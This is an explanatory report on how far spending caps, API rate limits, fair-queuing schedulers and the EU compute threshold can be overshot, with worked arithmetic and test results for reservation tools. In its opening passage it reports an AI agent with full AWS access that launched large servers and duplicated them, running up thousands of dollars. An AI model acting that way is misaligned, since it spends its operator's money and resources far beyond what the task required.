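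In May 2026 an AI agent ran up a large AWS bill while trying to index DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026) recorded the agent's request to join the network in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Its operator had given it full access to an AWS account. InfoQ reports that the agent decided it needed five large servers, then repeatedly reapplied its setup template and created duplicates. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

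This agent had no spending limit either, and a cap on its model use would not have helped, because the money went on servers. An AWS budget would have covered the servers but might have acted too late. Assuming a steady rate, the agent had spent $2,177 after eight hours and $3,266 after twelve. If the billing data was a full day behind, the budget would have acted no sooner than the operator did.

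InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and spent $14,000 in one day on Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The agency found out from its credit card. InfoQ cites a practitioner who noted that the whole amount could accumulate before a budget took effect.

The amounts below show what each of these cases would have cost during two different lags, at its average rate:

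| Case | Average per minute | Spent in 10 minutes | Spent in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen Gemini key | $28.58 | $286 | $13,719 |
| Stolen Bedrock keys | $9.72 | $97 | $4,667 |
| DN42 agent | $4.54 | $45 | $2,177 |
| Accounting agent | More than $830 | More than $8,300 | The whole $50,000 |

A ten-minute lag would have been tolerable in the first three cases, but in the last it would have cost more than the entire DN42 bill. Customers therefore can't bound the overshoot from a provider's published reporting lag alone. They also have to limit how fast their agents can spend.

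AWS customers can shorten the lag by monitoring actions instead of costs. According to InfoQ, AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records a server launch or model call within minutes, while the cost may take a day to appear. An alert based on the log could have reached the DN42 operator while the first servers were starting. Customers can also forbid an agent's account from launching large servers or using expensive models. AWS checks these rules before the action, so they work without billing data, but an agent can still spend a lot by launching many small servers.

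## Does reserving money before each call prevent overshoot?

Developers who need a stricter cap than providers offer can reserve money in their own software before each model call. As the earlier proof showed, this rules out overshoot if no call costs more than its reservation. The most detailed evidence on whether reserving works in practice comes from Khan, who collected reports of overspending agents, built a tool that reserves money, and tested it against existing software.

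### Why agents overspend

Khan's catalogue contains 63 confirmed incidents from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. Another 47 entries are mostly requests for budget controls or admissions by maintainers that a control was missing or broken. Khan chose projects that had a budget setting or a report of excessive cost, then searched their bug reports for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". A sample chosen this way shows that overspending recurs, but not how often. As a partial check, Khan also looked at 20 projects chosen by popularity alone and found possible cases in 12.

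The most common cause, found in 27 of the 110 entries, is a retry loop, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails. Another 22 entries involve software that reports costs wrongly or not at all, and 13 involve conversations that grow with every step. In 12 entries the software had no working budget control, and in 11 an agent handed work to several sub-agents. These counts are rough, because the two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately.

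One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. In another case, a component monitoring an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call, which would cost $10 at $5 per million. Developers often fixed such bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case of a fix before a user had paid.

### How the tool sets a maximum

Before each call, Khan's tool works out the most that the call could cost. For the output, it multiplies the output cap by the price per token. For the input, it counts the bytes in the request, since the text should contain no more tokens than bytes. It doubles this count for Claude models, because Anthropic's systems can add text to a request and the byte count alone was sometimes too low. With *m* as this safety margin, the reservation is

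$$r = p_{\text{in}} \times m \times \text{bytes} + p_{\text{out}} \times \text{output cap},$$

where *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> are the prices per input and output token.

Suppose a request of 4,000 bytes goes to a model that charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with an output cap of 1,000 tokens. The tool reserves 4 cents for the input and 2.5 cents for the output. If the request turns out to contain 1,000 tokens and the answer contains 300, the call costs 1.25 cents, about a fifth of the reservation.

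After a successful call, the tool settles the reservation at the cost the provider reports. If the call fails, the tool keeps the whole reservation, which is safer because the provider may still charge for the call.

Reserving money for a whole task would be harder, because nothing caps the number of calls. Agents tend to underestimate what a task will cost, and asking them for an estimate can be expensive. In tests by Bai and colleagues, two Claude models used more than twice as many tokens predicting a task's cost as doing it.

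### Tests against existing software

Khan reproduced a retry loop from the catalogue on Claude Sonnet 4 with a cap of 2 cents, running it 30 times under each of six controls. The five existing controls overshot the cap in every run, while the sixth, which reserves money before each call, never did. But only two of the five, LiteLLM and a cost monitor similar to AgentGuard, count dollars. The other three, from the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limit the number of steps. Khan included them because developers sometimes rely on them to control costs.

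A step limit controlled spending poorly in a second test, which used a cap of 0.54 cents and three other models. With AutoGen's limit of four turns, spending was 32 percent of the cap on GPT-4o mini but 908 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5. With the two controls that count dollars, spending ended between 105 and 168 percent of the cap. The reserving tool stayed under the cap on all three models, but on Haiku it refused the first call and spent nothing, so that result is weak evidence in its favour.

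Khan also tried a simplified Python version of the tool with a cruder estimate. Because it reserved too little before each call, it spent 168 percent of the cap with Haiku and 153 percent with Llama 3.3.

The 30 runs in each group are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Khan set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Repeated runs were nearly identical, so each group is closer to one observation than to 30. A better test used 160 runs with two models at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. No run exceeded its cap, and the tool never refused a call it should have allowed. Even if all 160 runs were independent, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2 percent. Khan designed and ran this test too, so it isn't an outside replication.

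For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates did just as well, with no overshoot in 30 runs. Simple arithmetic is enough if the estimate is not too low and the program checks the limit before every call.

### Several agents sharing a budget

Khan's test of shared counters, mentioned earlier, used three sub-agents running at once on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the main version of the test, each call cost 0.023 cents and the software estimated 0.031 cents. Khan ran each set-up 30 times, again at temperature zero:

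| Set-up | Budget (cents) | Calls allowed | Spent (cents) | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Python counter without a lock | 0.060 | 3 of 3 | 0.069 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared Python counter with a lock | 0.060 | 1 of 3 | 0.023 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 0.060 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Larger budget split three ways | 0.100 | 3 of 3 | 0.069 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared Rust counter with a lock | 0.060 | 1 of 3 | 0.001 | 0 of 30 |

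Without a lock, all three sub-agents saw the full budget, and each recorded its spending only after its call. A lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve from it. With the lock, the first sub-agent's reservation left 0.029 cents, so the software refused the other two. If one of them had waited for the first call to settle, 0.037 cents would have been available, enough for its call. The last row shows lower spending because Khan used a much shorter prompt there.

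Splitting the smaller budget gave each sub-agent 0.020 cents, less than one reservation, so none could start. The larger budget was enough for all three, but it would have been enough without a lock, since total spending was 0.069 cents. That row shows that sub-agents can run on a split budget, but not that splitting prevents an overshoot.

Khan's tool makes the unlocked version harder to write by accident. It uses Rust, a programming language in which a value can have a single owner. When an agent splits its budget, the original no longer exists, and the compiler rejects a program that tries to copy a budget or spend it twice. Khan translated the faulty Python counter into Rust in three ways, and none of them compiled. The tool helps by catching programmers' mistakes, since a correctly locked Python counter respects the cap just as well.

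Most of the projects in the catalogue use Python, whose compiler offers no such protection. The Rust version also covers only one running program, so agents on several machines need a shared reservation service. Any code with permission to create new budgets can still get around the cap.

### What reserving costs

Khan puts the tool's default reservations at four to six times the actual cost, but they varied widely. Across 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5, so a minority of calls had much larger reservations. An adaptive estimator lowered the median to 2.1 without slowing the calls. Exact token counting was slower but lowered it to between 1 and 1.1.

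Counting the input exactly doesn't predict how long the output will be. A ratio close to 1 therefore probably depends on answers that nearly fill their output cap, or on calls where the input makes up most of the cost. A short answer under a high cap would leave much of the reservation unused.

Khan measured the effect on useful work by adding the tool to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust. With a 5-cent cap and 40 tasks, the tool completed 22 tasks, refused 18, and spent 4.04 cents. The average task cost about 0.18 cents, but reservations averaged 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents. The tool therefore stopped with 0.96 cents left, enough for about five more tasks at the average cost.

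Reservations can also tie up cash. Khan gives the example of 1,000 sessions a day that cost 50 cents each. At six times the actual cost, the tool would reserve a total of $3,000 over the day for $500 of use. But each reservation lasts only until its call settles, so the amount tied up at any moment would usually be much smaller. Tying up cash matters most to customers who pay in advance, because for those who pay afterwards the reservation is only an entry in their own records.

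Another option is to leave a margin below the cap. *Everything but the Software* (2026), an experiment in AI-assisted software development, had a total budget of 300,000 credits, worth $3,000, but stopped admitting new work once spending and reserved amounts reached 270,000. Responses already in progress could still overshoot that lower limit, so the margin would protect the total only if the excess came to less than $300. Most individual sessions stopped at 270 of their 300 credits, which left a margin of 30 cents that a single expensive request could exceed.

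### When the maximum is too low

The guarantee in Khan depends on four assumptions about the provider:

- The estimate covers every input token on the bill.
- The model never produces more billed output than the output cap allows.
- The provider never reports less usage than it charges for.
- Prices stay the same during the session.

The tool calculates refunds from the usage the provider reports. If a call costs 4 cents but the provider reports 2, the tool refunds 2 cents too much, and the agent can spend that money again. Khan simulated this error in batches of 1,000 sessions. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions overshot, with an average overshoot of 13.9 percent of the cap. When it reported a fifth, every session overshot, by 137.9 percent on average. The tool couldn't detect the problem from its own records.

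This error occurs in practice. Khan cites four bug reports from Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, about missing or incorrect usage data. If a user cancels a response partway through, the final usage report may never arrive. In the simulation where providers reported a fifth of the true cost, comparing the records with the actual bill every three calls cut the average overshoot to 22.9 percent. This comparison requires up-to-date billing data, which some providers don't supply. A developer could avoid relying on usage reports by never refunding the unused part of a reservation, but if reservations were six times the actual cost, the agent could use only about a sixth of its budget.

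Reasoning models may break the assumption that the output cap limits how much text a call is billed for. These models generate intermediate text before they answer, and the provider may bill for it without showing it to the customer. Khan estimates that this hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer and argues that the output cap doesn't limit it. If so, a call could cost far more than its reservation.

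For OpenAI's models, whether reserving money prevents overshoot depends on which setting the developer uses. Atty explains in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, on OpenAI's developer forum, that the old `max_tokens` setting covered both the tokens OpenAI billed and the tokens the customer received. Hidden reasoning made those two numbers different, so OpenAI introduced `max_completion_tokens`. OpenAI now describes `max_output_tokens` as a cap on what the model generates, and a reply in the forum thread *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens* says that this includes reasoning. A developer who sets `max_output_tokens` can therefore reserve enough for the whole output, so Khan's objection appears too broad.

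The drawback is that reasoning can use up the entire allowance. In the forum thread *Responses API* (2026), a developer reports responses that used output tokens but contained no visible answer. The cap still limits the cost, but the customer may pay for nothing useful. If a provider's output cap leaves out reasoning, the developer has to limit reasoning separately and reserve money for it. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million would add about 1.5 cents to each reservation.

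### Limits on several resources

Agents can use up more than money. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose giving each agent a contract with separate limits on resources such as tokens, web searches, processing time and outside purchases. The contract ends when the agent reaches any one limit. If an agent delegates work, its sub-agents' budgets can't add up to more than its own, a rule Ye and Tan call conservation. They also suggest holding back 10 to 15 percent of the budget for coordination and unexpected costs, and letting other agents use what finished agents leave unspent.

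Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, using three agents that gathered information, analysed it and wrote a report. They report no violations of conservation, meaning that the agents' budgets never added up to more than the 100,000 tokens available. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. Keeping the combined budgets under the cap therefore doesn't ensure that each agent stays within its own budget. A reserve of 10 to 15 percent would not have covered the 16,000-token overshoot.

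The overshoot was possible because Agent Contracts measures token use only after each call, as Ye and Tan acknowledge. Khan nevertheless found no overshoot when testing Agent Contracts with a 2-cent cap, because the test checked an estimate before each call. Agent Contracts allowed one call and refused the next, just as Khan's tool did. It can give the same protection as Khan's tool if the developer makes that check every time.

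In another experiment, Ye and Tan had agents write and review code for 70 problems. Agents with contracts used 90 percent fewer tokens on average and solved 52.9 percent of the problems, compared with 60 percent for agents without them. The difference in success could be due to chance. Agents with contracts used an average of 3,461 tokens out of a budget of 50,000, so the token limit itself probably had little effect. Most of the savings probably came from limiting these agents to three rounds instead of six and telling them in their instructions how much budget remained.

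### When the outcome is unknown

Software can easily settle a reservation if it receives the result of the call, but the result may never arrive, for example if the connection fails after the provider has received the request. Suppose an agent reserves $5 to rent a server, sends the order, and crashes before the reply arrives. If the software returns the $5 but the order went through, the agent can spend the same money twice. If the software sends the order again, the agent may end up with two servers.

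Agent libOS, described by Zhang, records the intended action and its reservation before contacting the provider. After a crash, it applies the settlement rule described earlier, which keeps the full reservation if the action may have started and no better measurement exists. It also marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the action automatically. Some providers supply a receipt that can later establish the outcome. *Everything but the Software* takes a similar approach and never treats unknown usage as zero.

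Counting the full reservation protects the limit whether or not the action took place, if the reservation was large enough, but it may waste budget if the action never happened. In Zhang's system, the guarantee covers only what the software counts. The software reserves one model call and a maximum number of tokens, but that call may involve several attempts to reach the provider. Zhang's main tests with a real model recorded 189 calls and 195 attempts. A provider that charged for failed attempts could bill for more than the software had counted, so Zhang doesn't present these counts as a limit on spending.

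### Why a budget can't undo an action

Neither Agent Contracts nor Agent libOS can reverse an action that has already changed something outside its control. Agent Contracts can stop the agent before its next action, but it can't recall an email or recover the tokens that a finished call used. Agent libOS can restore its own saved state, but that doesn't recall the email or shut down a server the agent has rented. Cancelling the server would be a new action, which needs its own permission and might fail or cost more money.

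Limits on irreversible actions therefore have to work before those actions start. *The Irreversibility Budget* tests this in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents that share a $250,000 limit on unrecoverable losses. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert makes many of them buy at once. When the software checked each order only against that agent's own limits, losses exceeded the shared limit in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times it. When a circuit breaker stopped all purchases once losses reached the limit, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit with instant reporting and 2.2 times with a reporting lag of 50 time steps.

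Reserving part of the shared limit before each order kept losses within that limit in all 300 runs, but it also meant the software accepted only 14 percent of the orders in the buying rush. The software reserved 52 percent of each order's value, enough to cover the loss in 95 percent of cases but not the largest possible loss. The limit held because the average loss was only about 25 percent of an order's value, so smaller losses offset the larger ones. A run with enough unusually large losses could still exceed the limit.

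## How do API rate limits treat requests of unknown length?

A rate limit caps how much a customer can use in a given time, such as 100,000 output tokens a minute. Once the customer reaches it, the API refuses further requests for a while. Providers set these limits mainly to stop one customer from taking capacity that others need. Unlike overshooting a dollar cap, which costs the customer money, overshooting a rate limit mostly makes other customers wait longer.

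### Token buckets and fixed windows

Many rate limiters use a token bucket, which holds permits. Here, each permit allows one language-model token. The software adds permits at a steady rate *r* until the bucket reaches its capacity *b*. A request removes one permit for every token it uses, and the software refuses the request if the bucket holds too few permits.

In any period of length *t*, a customer can use at most *b* + *rt* tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* permits at the start, gains at most *rt* during the period, and can't go below zero. (In the earlier bounds, *r* was a spending rate and *t* a reporting lag.)

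Suppose the bucket holds 100,000 permits and gains 100,000 a minute. A customer who has been idle can use 100,000 tokens immediately and another 100,000 over the next minute, twice the nominal limit. Over an hour, the maximum is 6.1 million tokens, less than 2 percent above the nominal 6 million.

A smaller bucket allows smaller bursts. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that the company might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. If the bucket held only one request, a customer could send at most 61 in a minute, but two requests sent together would exceed the limit even after a long pause.

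The other common method, the fixed window, counts the tokens used in each clock minute and resets the count to zero when the next minute begins. Under a limit of 100,000 tokens per minute, a customer can use 100,000 tokens at 12:00:59 and another 100,000 at 12:01:00, which is twice the limit within two seconds.

| Most tokens in any | Fixed window of 100,000 a minute | Bucket of 100,000, same rate | Bucket of 10,000, same rate |
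|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 200,000 | 103,333 | 13,333 |
| 1 minute | 200,000 | 200,000 | 110,000 |
| 1 hour | 6,100,000 | 6,100,000 | 6,010,000 |

The window and the larger bucket allow the same amount over a minute or an hour, but the bucket releases the second 100,000 tokens gradually.

A bucket loses this advantage if it refills in large steps. The manual for agentgateway, a program that passes requests on to model providers, gives the example of a bucket that holds 5,000 tokens and gains 5,000 once an hour (*Rate limit token budgets*). Users could spend 5,000 just before the refill and 5,000 just after it.

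A sliding window avoids the problem at the boundary by always counting the previous 60 seconds. Databricks, a data company that also hosts language models, combines a sliding window with a token bucket and a small buffer for bursts, according to its *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas*.

### Reserving the output and refunding the rest

All these figures are based on the assumption that a request's token use is known when the software admits it, but the length of a language model's answer is still unknown at that point. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of real chatbot traffic in which answers ranged from 2 to 977 tokens.

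Before the model starts, an API can reserve as many output tokens as the answer could use. When a customer sets `max_tokens`, the cap on output length, Databricks reserves that many. In its example, a request reserves 500 tokens, the answer uses 350, and the system credits back 150, which other requests can use immediately. If the 500 tokens would not fit within the limit, Databricks rejects the request before processing it.

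As with dollar budgets, reserving too much reduces how many requests can run at once. A limit of 100,000 tokens has room for 200 requests that each reserve 500 tokens, but only ten that each reserve 10,000.

If the customer sets no cap on the length of an answer, Databricks reserves a default number of tokens and corrects the count afterwards, so a long answer may use more than its reservation. Reserving the longest answer the model can produce would not work for some models, because that length is far above the rate limit. The Kimi K3 model can produce 1,048,576 tokens in one response, while the default limit at Databricks is 40,000 output tokens a minute, so every request without a cap would be refused.

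### Reserving only part of the maximum

The size of such a default determines the possible overshoot. LiteLLM's *Separate ITPM / OTPM Rate Limits* describes a test feature that, for a request without an output cap, reserves the smaller of the model's longest possible answer and a quarter of the per-minute limit.

In LiteLLM's example, the limit is 100,000 output tokens a minute and the model can produce up to 32,768 per answer. Each uncapped request reserves a quarter of the limit, or 25,000 tokens, so four can run at once. If all four answers reach the maximum length, they total 131,072 tokens, 31 percent more than the limit. This total matches the earlier bound for reservations that are too low, *B* + *nd*, where *n* is 4 and each reservation falls short by *d* = 7,768 tokens.

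Developers can change the quarter to any fraction from 1 percent to 100 percent. At 1 percent, each request reserves only 1,000 tokens, so 100 could run at once and produce almost 3.3 million tokens, about 33 times the limit. At 33 percent, each request reserves the model's full 32,768 tokens, so three can run at once and produce at most 98,304 tokens. In this example, the default setting allows one more request at a time than the 33 percent setting, but could exceed the limit by 31 percent.

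The overshoot would usually be much smaller because most answers are far shorter than the maximum. In another of LiteLLM's examples, a request reserves 25,000 tokens but uses only 150, leaving 24,850 for other requests in the same minute.

LiteLLM uses fixed windows, which makes long answers harder to count. It applies a refund to the minute in which the request started, but counts any excess against the minute in which the answer finishes. If the four long answers finish at the start of a new minute, their excess of 31,072 tokens leaves 68,928 for that minute, enough for two more uncapped requests instead of four.

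If the answers finish at the end of a minute whose allowance other requests have already reserved, the excess does not limit later requests, because no allowance is left to reduce and the count returns to zero seconds later. A customer whose requests always followed this pattern could exceed the limit by 31 percent every minute.

### Charging after the response

Many gateways, which are programs that sit between a company's applications and its model providers, reserve no tokens for the output. Before forwarding a request, the gateway in Red Hat's *Configure token-based rate limiting with TokenRateLimitPolicy* checks whether the customer has already exceeded the limit. When the response arrives, the gateway reads the number of tokens used and adds it to the customer's total. WSO2's *Token based rate limiting* describes the same order. The request that crosses the limit still reaches the model,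 and the gateway rejects the next one.

The overshoot can be large when the limit is small and a user sends many requests at once. Red Hat gives the example of a free plan with a limit of 10,000 tokens a day. If a user has already used 9,990 tokens and sends 20 requests at once that each use 8,192 tokens, the total reaches 173,830, more than 17 times the limit.

WSO2 recommends adding a request limit when a customer needs both kinds of ceiling. The gateway can enforce this limit before the call, as LiteLLM can with its cap on the number of calls. But a request limit is a poor substitute for a token limit, because one request may contain a sentence and another a whole document.

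Some gateways check the limit twice. For example, agentgateway checks it when the request arrives and again when the response comes back, because the provider reports the number of output tokens only in the response.

### Can Envoy AI Gateway check in advance?

Envoy AI Gateway's *Usage-based Rate Limiting* tells developers to count a request as zero tokens on arrival and to count its actual tokens once the response reports them. With these settings, the gateway has no token figure for an incoming request and can compare only past use with the limit. The manual nevertheless appears to describe a check before the action, since it says the gateway rejects a request if processing it "would exceed the configured token limit".

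According to the manual, when the limit is zero and requests are charged by token, Envoy AI Gateway admits the first request and denies those that follow. A system that checked the coming charge would refuse every request that uses tokens, including the first. Alauda's *Configuring Token Quotas*, another company's guide to the same software, also explains that the token cost is known only after the response. Envoy AI Gateway is therefore charge-after when developers follow its recommended settings, despite the description of an advance check.

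### Counting tokens as the model produces them

A provider that runs the model itself can count output before the answer is complete. Anthropic counts output tokens toward the rate limit as the model produces them, regardless of `max_tokens`, so setting a high cap doesn't use up any of a customer's limit. At Databricks, a high cap reduces the number of requests a customer can run at once.

Counting tokens during generation keeps the tally more current than charging at the end. Suppose a customer with a limit of 100,000 tokens starts 100 requests together, and each answer has reached 1,000 tokens. Without any refill, a real-time count has reached the limit, so the provider can refuse the next request. A gateway that counts tokens only after each response is complete still has a tally of zero and would admit that request.

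The possible overshoot depends on whether the provider stops answers already under way when the limit is reached. Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify this. If the provider stops them, it can keep output very close to the limit, but customers receive incomplete answers. If it lets them finish, each can add its remaining output to the overshoot.

The table compares the rules for a customer who has 100,000 tokens available and sends 40 requests at once, each with `max_tokens` set to 5,000. The comparison excludes any refill.

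| Rule | Requests that start at once | Their output if every answer reaches 5,000 | Their output if every answer stops at 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve and refund | 20 | 100,000 | 7,000 |
| Charge after the response | 40 | 200,000 | 14,000 |
| Count during generation and let answers finish | 40 | 200,000 | 14,000 |
| Count during generation and cut answers off | 40 | About 100,000 | 14,000 |

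When answers are short, reserving capacity delays half the requests for no benefit. The delayed requests can start as soon as the first answers finish and release their reservations.

Providers also differ in which tokens they count. By default, Anthropic doesn't count input reread from a stored copy. If 80 percent of a customer's input comes from stored copies, the customer could send 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute. A rate limit therefore doesn't always cap how much text a model processes.

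### Sharing capacity through carried debt

Rate limits can leave a server partly idle, because they block a busy customer's requests even when nobody else needs the capacity. The server can instead choose whose request to process next so that waiting customers get roughly equal shares. Network engineers developed methods for this decades ago to share a connection among streams of packets of different sizes.

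*Efficient Fair Queuing Using Deficit Round-Robin* (Shreedhar and Varghese, 1996) describes a router that gives each stream its own queue and a counter that starts at zero. The router visits the queues in turn, each time adding a fixed allowance, called a quantum, to that queue's counter. It sends a packet only if the packet's size is no larger than the counter, and then subtracts that size. With a quantum of 500 bytes, a queue might send a 200-byte packet and have 300 bytes left. If the next packet is 750 bytes, it has to wait until the next visit, when the counter rises to 800.

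Deficit round robin is a check-before rule, so its counter never becomes negative. It requires each packet's size in advance, which is easy for a router to determine but not for a server running a language model.

Three years later, Hari, Varghese and Parulkar described a version called surplus round robin in *An Architecture for Packet-Striping Protocols*, which subtracts each packet's size from the queue's counter after sending it. A queue may send whenever its counter is positive, even if the next packet is larger than the counter. If the counter falls below zero, the queue's allowance in the next round is reduced by the shortfall. They wanted to choose the next queue using only the packets already sent, so that a receiving computer could predict where the next packet would arrive.

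In their example, a queue has packets of 550, 150 and 300 bytes and a quantum of 500 bytes. In the first round, the queue sends the 550-byte packet and its counter falls to −50. The next quantum raises the counter to 450, exactly enough to send the other two packets in the second round. Deficit round robin would send nothing in the first round and all three packets in the second. Either way, the queue sends 1,000 bytes over two rounds, which equals its two quanta.

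A queue that starts from zero and always has packets waiting can fall behind the total of its quanta by up to one maximum-size packet under deficit round robin, or get ahead by up to the same amount under surplus round robin. Like the debt between budget periods, this error doesn't build up. Shreedhar and Varghese find that, over any interval, the amounts sent by two busy queues with equal quanta differ by at most twice the maximum packet size plus one quantum.

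### The Virtual Token Counter

Sheng and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter. The server keeps a counter of the service each customer has received. When there is room for another request, the server chooses the waiting customer with the lowest counter. It adds to that counter for the input when it admits the request, and for each output token as the model produces it, so the scheduler doesn't require the length of an answer in advance.

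The server also stops customers from saving up priority by staying idle. When a customer with no waiting requests sends a new one, the server raises that customer's counter to at least the lowest counter among the customers already waiting. In a test without this rule, a customer who had sent few requests in the first five minutes received much more than an equal share in the next five.

The main result is a bound on unfairness. Let *W*<sub>f</sub> and *W*<sub>g</sub> be the service that two customers receive during any period in which both always have requests waiting. Then

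$$|W_f - W_g| \le 2\max(w_p L_{\text{input}},\; w_q M),$$

where *w*<sub>p</sub> and *w*<sub>q</sub> are the costs the scheduler assigns to an input and an output token, *L*<sub>input</sub> is the longest possible input, and *M* is the most tokens that fit in the server's memory for running requests.

The bound does not depend on the length of the period. The counters of waiting customers can differ by at most the larger of *w*<sub>p</sub>*L*<sub>input</sub> and *w*<sub>q</sub>*M*. Only the customer with the lowest counter can start another request, so a customer who is ahead can gain more only from requests already running, and those must fit in memory. The service a customer receives during a period equals the increase in their counter. Two customers' increases can therefore differ by at most the gap at the start plus the gap at the end, which gives the factor of two.

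In the main experiments, an input token counted as one unit and an output token as two, the memory held 10,000 tokens, and no input in the real traffic was longer than 1,021 tokens. These values give a bound of 40,000 units, or 20,000 output tokens, a difference that is large over a few seconds but small over a day.

Sheng and colleagues prove that if a server never interrupts a request and never leaves usable memory empty for the sake of fairness, some pattern of requests produces a gap of at least *w*<sub>q</sub>*M*. The Virtual Token Counter's bound is normally twice that, so no scheduler of this kind can do much better. Reserving part of the memory for each customer would reduce the gap, but some of that memory might sit unused.

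The scheduler shares capacity without capping any customer's total use. If nobody else is waiting, one customer can use the whole server, so the scheduler can't replace a spending limit.

Sheng and colleagues also compared it with ordinary rate limits on ten minutes of real chatbot traffic. They treated requests to 27 different models as if they came from 27 customers of one server. A lower gap means more equal service:

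| Rule | Average gap | Largest gap | Tokens processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 252 | 368 | 779 |
| At most 5 requests a minute each | 84 | 144 | 340 |
| At most 20 requests a minute each | 196 | 447 | 694 |

The strictest rate limit produced the most equal service, but only by refusing so many requests that the server processed less than half as many tokens. A limit of 20 requests had a lower average service gap than the Virtual Token Counter but a higher maximum gap, and it still reduced the server's output by 11 percent.

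Predicting the length of answers can reduce the gap further. The server counts the predicted output against the customer's usage when it admits a request, then corrects the count as it generates the answer. In a test with two overloaded customers and answers of equal length, predictions that could be wrong by up to 50 percent cut the average gap from 104 to 13. On the real traffic, predicting from the average length of each customer's last five answers reduced the gap only from 252 to 240, and even perfect predictions reduced it only to 228. The worst-case bound stays the same because a prediction can still be too low.

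## When does a compute threshold take effect?

A developer whose model passes a compute threshold can usually keep training, but it may have to notify a regulator, publish a safety plan or test the model. The closest equivalent of an overshoot is therefore the compute the developer uses between passing the threshold and the duty taking effect.

A rule can apply when the developer plans a training run, when the run's total compute crosses the threshold, when the developer releases the model, or after something has gone wrong. If it applies at the planning stage, there is no overshoot, because the developer hasn't used any compute yet. A rule that applies at release doesn't limit overshoot, since training is over by then and may have used a hundred times the threshold.

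*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A developer can meet that requirement without changing how much it trains.

### The EU threshold

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, the law presumes that a model trained with more than that in total is as capable as the most advanced ones. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

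The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that this threshold will be met". The notice can arrive before or after the crossing, depending on how early the provider can tell that the model will cross. The other duties begin when the model crosses the threshold, even if the Commission doesn't know about it yet.

A provider can argue in its notice that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so objecting does not delay them.

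The duties apply only to companies that place a model on the EU market. This includes offering the model through an API or inside a product, and can include internal use if the company needs the model to provide a service to others or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that does none of these things has no duties under these rules, however much compute it used to train the model.

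The Act's preamble explains why regulators can expect early notice. Developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The Commission's full guidelines from 2025 ask them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. One common method uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out the adjustments.

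Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the threshold. If the developer later adds a stage of reinforcement learning that uses 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the total rises to 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the threshold. The two weeks would then start when the developer decides on the extra stage, or at the latest when the total crosses the threshold.

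### Two weeks on 100,000 chips

The other common way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Suppose a developer trains one model on 100,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. That is about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Suppose also that the chips run without interruption and that all their work counts toward the model's total. In 14 days they perform

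$$10^5 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 14 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. This is nearly five times the EU threshold.

The cluster reaches the threshold itself in just under three days. If the developer learns of the crossing only when it happens and sends its notice on the last permitted day, the total has by then reached 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The calculation is the same as for a spend cap with a reporting lag, where the overshoot is the rate *r* times the delay *t*. It depends heavily on the size of the cluster:

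| Chips | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Compute in the next 14 days | Total when notice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

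For the smallest cluster, two weeks barely matter. For the largest, the delay accounts for nearly all the compute.

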